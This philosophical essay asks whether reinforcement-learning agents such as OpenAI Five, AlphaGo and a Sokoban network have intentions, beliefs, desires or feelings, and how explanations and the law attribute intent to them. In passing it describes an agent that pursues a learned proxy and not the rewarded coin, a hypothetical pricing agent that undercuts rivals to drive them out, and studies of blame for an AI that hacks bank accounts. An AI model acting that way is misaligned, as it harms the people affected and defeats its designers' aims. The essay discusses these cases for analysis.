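*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) objects to Bratman's view that intentions start planning, on the grounds that planning works differently in model-based reinforcement learning. There, an agent plans by simulating the outcomes of future decisions, and it can evaluate an end only together with the steps that lead to it. Deciding to get a drink and deciding how to move one's arm can be parts of the same simulation. If human planning also works this way, intentions do not come before the planning they are supposed to start.

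This would remove one reason for denying that game-playing agents have intentions, which is that they never separately settle on a goal. But intentions also tend to persist, and the Sokoban network updates its routes at every step. When researchers stopped forcing it to follow a worse plan, it usually returned to a better one. Researchers could test its commitment by offering it a slightly shorter route when it is halfway along a good one. An agent that always switches has a plan that guides its next move but little commitment to that plan, so "plan" is a safer word than "intention" for what it has.

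### Scoring OpenAI Five on five dimensions

Dung thinks that sorting systems into agents and non-agents tells us too little, and instead describes agency along five dimensions. A system must have some goal-directedness to be an agent. An agent can score high on some dimensions and low on others, and there is no overall score. The table applies these dimensions to OpenAI Five.

| Dimension | What it measures | OpenAI Five |
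|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | At the low end, whether attributing goals helps to predict behaviour. At the high end, whether the system calculates the value of its actions from their outcomes | Clearly meets the low standard. Unknown for the high one |
| Autonomy | Acting without prompting, and relying on learning more than on built-in knowledge | Fairly high, apart from the hand-written rules and its inability to learn during a match |
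| Efficacy | Affecting the world without human help | Low, because it acts only in a virtual world |
| Planning | Learned sensitivity to instrumental value, and coherent plans over long periods | Meets the minimum through its training. How far ahead it plans is unknown |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons | No evidence of reflection, and uncertain evidence of beliefs |

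The unknowns in the goal-directedness and planning rows both concern what the network computes. Psychologists investigate a similar question in animals by making an outcome less valuable. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter later makes the food unpleasant while the lever is out of reach. If the rat presses less as soon as the lever returns, it was acting on the value of the food, whereas if it keeps pressing, it was acting from habit.

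The final version of OpenAI Five could not take this test, because nothing in its input could indicate that gold had lost its value. OpenAI once varied the team-spirit setting between games and gave the network the current value. Researchers could train an agent that receives all its reward settings this way, then test it on combinations it has never encountered. If its play immediately changed in sensible ways, that would suggest that it works out what to do from the value of each outcome.

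Dung and Butlin disagree about the last row. Dung counts Butlin's forward search as a high level of goal-directedness but thinks acting for reasons requires more. The brain unconsciously calculates the outcomes of arm movements, and Dung does not want those calculations to count as acting for reasons. Dung therefore proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. OpenAI Five almost certainly can't do that. But Dung proposes this as a sufficient condition for intentional agency and leaves open whether there are others, so an agent that fails it might still act for reasons.

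### Reward, value and learned goals as candidates for desire

What an agent would need in order to have desires depends on the theory of desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held kind of theory ties desire to action. In a refined version, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder, building on Dretske, instead holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning.

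Schroeder's theory seems to favour reward. But in OpenAI Five, the training program calculated the reward, and the network never received it. Animals have no outside program to do this for them. Haas cites the argument that an animal has to derive rewards from its own sensations, such as the taste of an apple. If any part of OpenAI's system had desires in Schroeder's sense, it was the network and the training program together, and they lost those desires when learning stopped. The agent would then have wanted to win throughout its training, but not when it played the world champions.

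The value estimate at least comes from the network itself, but in OpenAI Five it helped to train the policy and did not choose the actions. OpenAI could have deleted this output before the match without changing how any hero moved. Value estimates have more influence on actions in DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimate, and in AlphaGo, where they guide the search. But even then, an estimate of future reward resembles a belief about one's prospects as much as a desire. It also doesn't distinguish ends, such as drinking coffee, from means, such as grinding the beans.

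A learned goal is the best candidate for a desire. In the terms of the action-based theory, I mean an internal state that represents an outcome and directs the agent towards it by whatever route is best given its information. Such a goal can differ from the reward, as it may have done in the agent that collected more keys than it could use. It also has to be more than a fixed tendency. The encyclopedia mentions the objection that a simple action-based theory would attribute a desire to stutter to anyone who stutters, and an agent that always runs right may have a similar habit.

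In the Sokoban network, signals near the target squares start the routes that boxes follow. These signals could be part of a learned goal of getting boxes onto targets. To test this, researchers could make the network represent a target on an empty square. If the network then pushed boxes there from many starting positions, around any obstacles, it would be acting much as the action-based theory requires. Although every reinforcement learner has a reward, only some may have a learned goal, so researchers have to check each agent separately.

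### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block argues that behaving intelligently is not enough to be intelligent. In his best-known example, programmers give a machine a list of every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that start with the exchange so far, picks one at random and types its next line. Its replies are always sensible, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

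If Block is right, having beliefs and desires takes more than being predictable in terms of them. A defender of Dennett's later view might reply that no such machine could exist. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is using it to dispute a claim about what intelligence is.

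That answer works against a definition, but less well against someone who treats successful mental descriptions as evidence, because real systems have limited storage. Even if only two observations were possible at each step of a Dota game, there would be about 268 million possible histories after 28 steps, or less than four seconds, which is more than OpenAI Five's 159 million weights. The network can't store a separate action for each history, so it must respond to features that many situations share, though those features might be much cruder than beliefs.

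*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues, against Block, that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This argument would be hard to apply to an agent that plays better than we do and whose behaviour is our only evidence.

Block thinks a machine's intelligence would be its own if engineers gave it general ways of learning and solving problems. There are therefore two separate problems with his look-up machine. Its answers repeat what other people thought of, and its processing is too simple. A small Q-learning program also looks up its actions in a table, but it filled in that table by trial and error, so it doesn't repeat anyone else's thoughts. Its processing is still hardly richer than that of Block's machine. Butlin would call this program an agent, so an agent in Butlin's minimal sense may have nothing that deserves to be called a belief.

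AlphaStar learned a great deal on its own, but when it built a barrier of supply depots with gaps in it, it was probably repeating a human idea without the reason behind it.

### Whether the agent's meanings are its own

John Searle's objection applies even to programs with rich internal processing. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, Searle imagines himself in a room, following a program for responding to Chinese characters. His answers convince people outside that someone in the room knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand the language. He concludes that running a program can make a computer appear to understand language but cannot produce real understanding, because the program only manipulates symbols by rules, and any meaning the symbols have comes from the people who write and read them.

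The objection has some force against OpenAI Five. One of its 16,000 input numbers stands for an enemy's health because OpenAI's engineers decided that it should. Searle could also carry out the network's multiplications by hand for a whole game without learning that the game was about heroes and towers.

Dretske's theory offers a reply. No engineer decided what any of the LSTM's 4,096 units should stand for. If training connected a unit to retreating because the unit tracked nearby enemies, then the unit has the function of indicating enemies, whether or not anyone ever looks at it. This holds even though OpenAI chose the reward, just as a dog's beliefs are its own even though its trainer chose the rewards. A defender can also say that the person doing the multiplications plays the part of the computer's processor, which nobody claims has beliefs about Dota.

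Searle would not accept this, because he thinks that meaning depends on causal powers that brains have and programs lack. He considered a robot whose program receives input from a camera and controls its limbs, and held that these connections only give the person in the room more symbols to handle. Better probes would not change his mind, because they reveal more about the program and his objection applies to all programs. But anyone who takes this position must also reject the argument from opacity, because if no program can have beliefs, it makes no difference whether we understand the program.

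### Whether a game is too small a world for concepts

A milder objection is that an agent trained on only one game has too little to connect its representations to. A person who believes that an enemy is attacking a tower also knows that towers are buildings, that buildings can collapse and that enemies have aims. OpenAI Five's representation of a tower may connect only to its representations of gold, danger and attacking.

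Dung makes this objection more precise by adopting conditions for belief from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak. An agent's information has to be separate enough from its motivation to combine with different motives and with other information. The information also needs some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects or properties, and the agent has to adjust the information when it gets new evidence.

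A neuron fails the first of these conditions if it registers "an opponent has our flag" and makes the agent give chase whatever else is going on, which makes it more like an alarm than a belief. The case for belief would be much stronger if the same information made the agent chase the carrier in one situation and guard the exit in another. The Capture the Flag agent's neuron for an opponent holding a flag drew on two different visual cues, which is modest evidence that the agent combines information.

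Knowing about only one narrow subject does not in itself prevent an agent from having concepts. Someone could have a chess player's concept of a bishop without knowing about churches or any other game. But a chess player told that bishops may now move only three squares can apply the new rule at once. DQN needed separate training for each Atari game, and lost its ability to play one when it trained on another. KataGo could not extend what it had learned about the safety of groups to ring-shaped groups. These failures are better evidence that the agents lack concepts than the narrowness of their knowledge is.

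Even when an agent meets the conditions, our words may misdescribe its beliefs. If we say "it believes that the tower is about to fall", we attribute the human concept of a tower to the agent, which may represent only that something nearby will soon yield a reward if it keeps attacking.

### Whether reward could feel good or bad

An agent could meet every condition so far without feeling anything. In *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* (2026), Butlin asks what a system would need, besides consciousness, to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

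Butlin tentatively suggests that such an experience picks out something current or imagined, such as an action, a situation or an object, and motivates a response that treats it as good or bad. Touching a bruise hurts, for example, and the pain makes us stop. The experience may also have to feed into further thought instead of causing the action directly. Butlin argues that non-living systems could qualify too, because conscious experience depends on what happens inside a system, and non-living systems could copy the relevant processes.

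In ordinary model-free training of a network without memory, reward is a poor candidate for pleasure or displeasure. The training program uses it to change the weights after the network has produced its output, so it does not affect how the network processed that input. Much the same applies to OpenAI Five, which has memory but did not receive its reward as an input. DQN's action values seem to Butlin more like feelings of motivation than like pleasure or displeasure, because they result from evaluating actions and do not feed into further thought. AlphaGo's value network fits the conditions better, because it evaluates positions that might arise and its evaluations affect which moves the program chooses, even after training. The conditions leave consciousness as a further requirement, and none of this shows that AlphaGo meets it.

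## Whether explanations and law should speak of an agent's intentions

People can have practical reasons to say that an agent wants or intends something even if it has no mind. A prisoner may want to know why a computer program classed them as dangerous, and a court may have to decide who is responsible when a program breaks the law. Both need answers even though philosophers still disagree about what a belief is.

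### Explaining a decision to the person it affects

Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, argues that an explanation roughly in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough for judging whether a machine's decision was justified. The explanation must let people predict the system's outputs significantly better than chance, even for new inputs, but it need not describe the network's actual computation.

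One of Zerilli's arguments is that when a machine takes over a decision that a person used to make, we should normally expect the same kind of explanation from both. Judges explain a sentence by saying what they believed about the offender and what they hoped to achieve. We don't ask them for brain scans, although brains are at least as hard to read as neural networks. Zerilli also values these explanations for being short. If a council bans tall buildings, residents learn more from the two or three considerations that persuaded most of its members than from images of the members' brains.

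Zerilli applies this to a network that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending. Its "beliefs" are the facts it receives about a prisoner and the generalisations it has learned. For example, it might have learned that prisoners over 21 are high-risk if their offence is rated above 8 out of 10 for seriousness. Someone who knows the main generalisations can predict that the network will classify a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offence rated 7 as low-risk. If the network had learned to associate Hispanic heritage with crime, a prisoner could use that to challenge the score.

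Zerilli claims only that something plays the same role in explaining the network's outputs as beliefs play in explaining a person's actions, not that the network literally has beliefs. Researchers can test this kind of as-if attribution. "It wants the coin" fails for the CoinRun agent because it gives wrong predictions once the coin moves. "It keeps its paddle level with the opponent's" does better in Pong, but mentions no belief or desire. Zerilli accepts that explanations without mental terms are just as good if they are equally short and accurate. An agent's opacity is therefore a reason to look for a short description that predicts its behaviour, but not to prefer one in mental terms.

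An explanation can also predict a model's outputs accurately but misdescribe how the model works. Suppose a risk model uses age and criminal history, which correlate with race, but never receives a prisoner's race. An explanation that cites race might still predict the scores accurately. Zerilli considers it partly misleading but still valuable, because it draws attention to the correlation. That may be enough for a prisoner who wants to appeal, but an engineer who has to correct the model needs to know which inputs it uses. Zerilli agrees that repairing and controlling a system can require a deeper explanation.

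### What users without technical training need

Some researchers who study robots and virtual agents go further than Zerilli and argue that people without technical training can understand and predict complex agents in everyday social situations only by treating them as if they had intentions. When AlphaGo played its surprising move against Lee Sedol, commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. A description of the network's calculations would hardly have helped a Go player learn from the move, but the player could ask how the move might help someone trying to win.

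These researchers set aside whether the agent really has intentions, but they require that users know what kind of system it is before they use it, and they hold its designers responsible for telling them. Otherwise an agent that seems to have intentions may deceive people. Users should also be able to drop the mental description when it stops helping, for example when a robot vacuum cleaner gets stuck.

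The claim that there is no other way is too strong. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row exploited its habit of fighting as a group and its slowness to defend its main building. Players can describe both habits without mentioning beliefs or desires, and anyone who assumed the agent would do whatever was best for winning would have expected a better defence.

Mental terms can also lead people to expect too much of an agent. After an accident involving one of Uber's self-driving cars, some people were surprised that the car did not know that pedestrians might cross the road in the wrong place. Telling them that the car was a machine would not have corrected this expectation, because they also needed to know what it could and could not recognise.

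### The cost of borrowing psychological terms

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see little harm in words such as "memory" and "learning", which have established technical meanings or are very broad. They are more concerned about "agency", "perception" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others). Psychologists have argued for decades about how to test for theory of mind in chimpanzees, and an AI researcher who uses the term may not know what evidence psychologists require.

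One of Shevlin and Halina's examples is ToMnet, a network that learned to predict the behaviour of other agents in a simple grid world. It passed a false-belief test, which requires predicting what someone with outdated information will do. Psychologists would say that ToMnet read behaviour without attributing beliefs to anyone. Shevlin and Halina find this remarkable because it shows that reading behaviour is enough to pass such a test. A researcher who reported only that the network had a theory of mind would have missed that result.

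They also warn that psychological terms can suggest moral or legal conclusions. A reader who learns that an agent is "intrinsically motivated" may assume it has desires and perhaps even moral responsibility. Familiar words can also keep researchers from noticing processes that need new names. For instance, saying that KataGo falsely believed its stones were safe describes its mistake but not the suspected cause, counting the same liberties more than once.

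Understanding a network better would not automatically settle which words to use to describe it. Shevlin and Halina point out that scientists still disagree about what underlies theory of mind or perception in human adults. Even a complete account of a machine's workings might therefore leave open whether it has these abilities.

### How readily people attribute guilty states of mind

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, gave 513 people a story about Jarvis, who uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, depending on the version. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that Jarvis knew the groundwater would be polluted and wanted to pollute it.

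Participants gave the human, the company and the robot broadly similar ratings for knowledge and desire. The average rating for desire was below the midpoint in every version. They also rated weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution, and did not favour these for the robot. Stuart and Kneer infer that people do not speak merely metaphorically when they attribute mental states to robots. But half the stories stated that Jarvis knew, so participants who agreed may have been repeating what they had read. They could also agree with both wordings, since anyone who knows about the pollution has information about it.

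The earlier experiments that Stuart and Kneer review had mixed results on whether people attribute intentions to artificial agents. People were as willing to attribute deceptive intentions to robots as to humans, but unwilling to attribute artistic intentions to AI systems that make art. In several studies, 60% to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming an artificial agent for breaking a moral norm. In another study, about 60% said a particular robot had no mind.

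Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested whether blame depends on who makes the decisions. About 160 people read one of three stories in which an AI system gets money by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much the AI and its user were to blame and to what extent each could foresee the outcome.

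| Who decides | Blame for AI | Blame for user | Foresight of AI | Foresight of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses the goal and the method | 47.4 | 86.7 | 51.9 | 81.0 |
| User chooses the goal, AI the method | 73.7 | 49.7 | 68.9 | 42.3 |
| AI chooses both | 73.2 | 49.4 | 69.3 | 41.3 |

Participants blamed the AI more than the user when the AI had chosen to hack the accounts, and whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference. But when the human and the AI swapped roles in the story, participants consistently saw the human as the greater cause, even for the same action.

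The book *How Humans Judge Machines* concludes from dozens of experiments that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Stuart and Kneer's results do not fit this well, since what the robot Jarvis knew affected participants' judgements far more than whether harm occurred. Participants even blamed Jarvis less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented harm, perhaps because real harm made them look for a human to hold responsible.

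None of these results shows that people attribute mental states because a system is opaque. In one experiment that Stuart and Kneer cite, participants attributed more mental states to an AI system when they received information about its algorithm.

### What intent does in law

Courts cannot observe anyone's intentions, so they usually infer them from what people do. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) gives the example of a man who signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had seemed serious. Courts can also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds of their own.

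Gervais and Nay therefore want courts to be able to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, so that they can hold the people or companies behind it responsible. The law firm Jones Walker quotes their summary that "the AI is the means of attribution, not its target". This is again an as-if attribution, but it could cost a company a great deal of money.

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Gervais and Nay criticise, describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. On their view, the law can instead judge people by whether they behaved reasonably. That works for many kinds of harm, but some offences are defined by intent. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (Ashton and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of competition law, which often prohibits conduct intended to drive rivals out of business, so a price cut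 may be legal or illegal depending on its purpose. Fraud often involves an intention to deceive, and Ashton adds murder and offences that involve intending to commit a further crime.

Ashton and Franklin argue that if courts refuse to look for intent in algorithms, they cannot enforce intent-based laws against them. PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges* describes a related problem, in which a company lets an AI system write to investors and nobody checks its statements. If a statement is false, it may be that nobody knew it was false. Legislators could make it an offence to use such a system recklessly, but this would be a different offence from intentional fraud.

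### Applying a definition of intent to a model-free agent

Ashton and Franklin use a definition by the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Someone intends an outcome X by an action if:

1. they want X;
2. they believe that the action might bring about X;
3. they act because of that belief.

The definition doesn't mention planning. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a model-free agent wants X if its training rewarded X more than other outcomes. Training also made the agent more likely to choose actions that raised the chance of X. The agent now takes those actions because of that experience, which could satisfy the definition's conditions about belief.

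Ashton and Franklin compare the behaviour of model-free agents to habits and intuitive reactions, which people can perform intentionally without deliberating. But the philosopher they rely on, Markus Schlosser, holds that intentional action depends on a conscious intention, even if the person formed it long ago. For example, a driver who brakes out of habit once decided to learn to drive. Nobody has shown that a model-free agent ever had such an intention. Ashton and Franklin also mention automatism, the legal defence for people who act without awareness, for example while asleep. They acknowledge that model-free agents may be unable to act intentionally if they behave this way.

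Inferring an agent's desires from its reward is also risky. The CoinRun agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, so by this reasoning it wanted the coin, but it ran past the coin when Langosco and colleagues moved it.

The weakest step is inferring what the agent believes from how it was trained. Suppose a shop trains a model-free agent to set prices and rewards it for profit. In training, selling at a loss often drove small rivals out of business, and profits then rose. The agent now sells at a loss whenever a small rival opens nearby. Ashton and Franklin would count the rival's closure as intended if it is a necessary means to the profit. But the agent may have learned only to cut prices when it detects a small rival, without representing that low prices drive rivals out of business, even though they often did so in training.

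Ashton and Franklin share this doubt, writing that "perhaps we are stretching belief too far". They suggest that a model-free agent may count as intentional only when we consider it together with its training environment. Including the environment helps explain where the agent's behaviour came from, but the law is usually concerned with what an actor had in mind at the time of the act.

Their other suggestion builds on Duff's test of failure, by which we intend the effects whose absence would make our action a failure in our own eyes. For an agent with a value function, they propose looking for disappointment. One way to measure it is the error

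R + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the total reward the agent expected before an event, R is the reward it received, and V(s′) is what it expects afterwards. If the pricing agent expected 10 units of profit, received none, and expects only 4 after learning that its rival will stay open, the error is about −6 (with γ close to 1).

But people can be disappointed when something they never tried to bring about fails to happen. An umbrella seller may be disappointed by a dry day without having intended it to rain. Similarly, the pricing agent's value estimate would fall when its rival survived even if it had cut prices only to attract customers, because a surviving rival is bad for profits either way. And in a system like OpenAI Five, engineers could delete the value estimate after training without changing any action, leaving no estimate to test.

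### What evidence from inside an agent could add

Some model-free agents can predict the effects of their actions, contrary to Ashton and Franklin's assumption that such agents only look their actions up. The Sokoban network is model-free, but it represents the routes its boxes will take, and researchers changed its moves by editing those representations. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether an agent has something like a belief about what its action will bring about.

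Researchers could look inside the pricing agent for a representation of the rival's future closure. If they found one, they could edit it so that the agent represented the rival as certain to stay open. If the agent then stopped selling at a loss, and equally large random edits did not have this effect, this would be good evidence that it cut prices because it expected the rival to close. If it kept selling at a loss, the case for intent would be weaker. The court would still have to decide whether such a representation legally counts as a belief.

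Opacity alone could not prove intent. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on the law of England and Wales, even says that AI systems are hard to explain partly because they do not have conceptual models of the world in the way people do. That claim is too general to decide a particular case, since a network can be opaque whether or not it represents the consequences of its actions.

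Courts would also have to avoid rewarding companies for not investigating their own agents. If prosecutors always needed evidence of intent from inside the network, a company could protect itself by never looking for any. Courts could instead infer intent from an agent's conduct, as they do with people, and let the company present experiments on the network in its defence.
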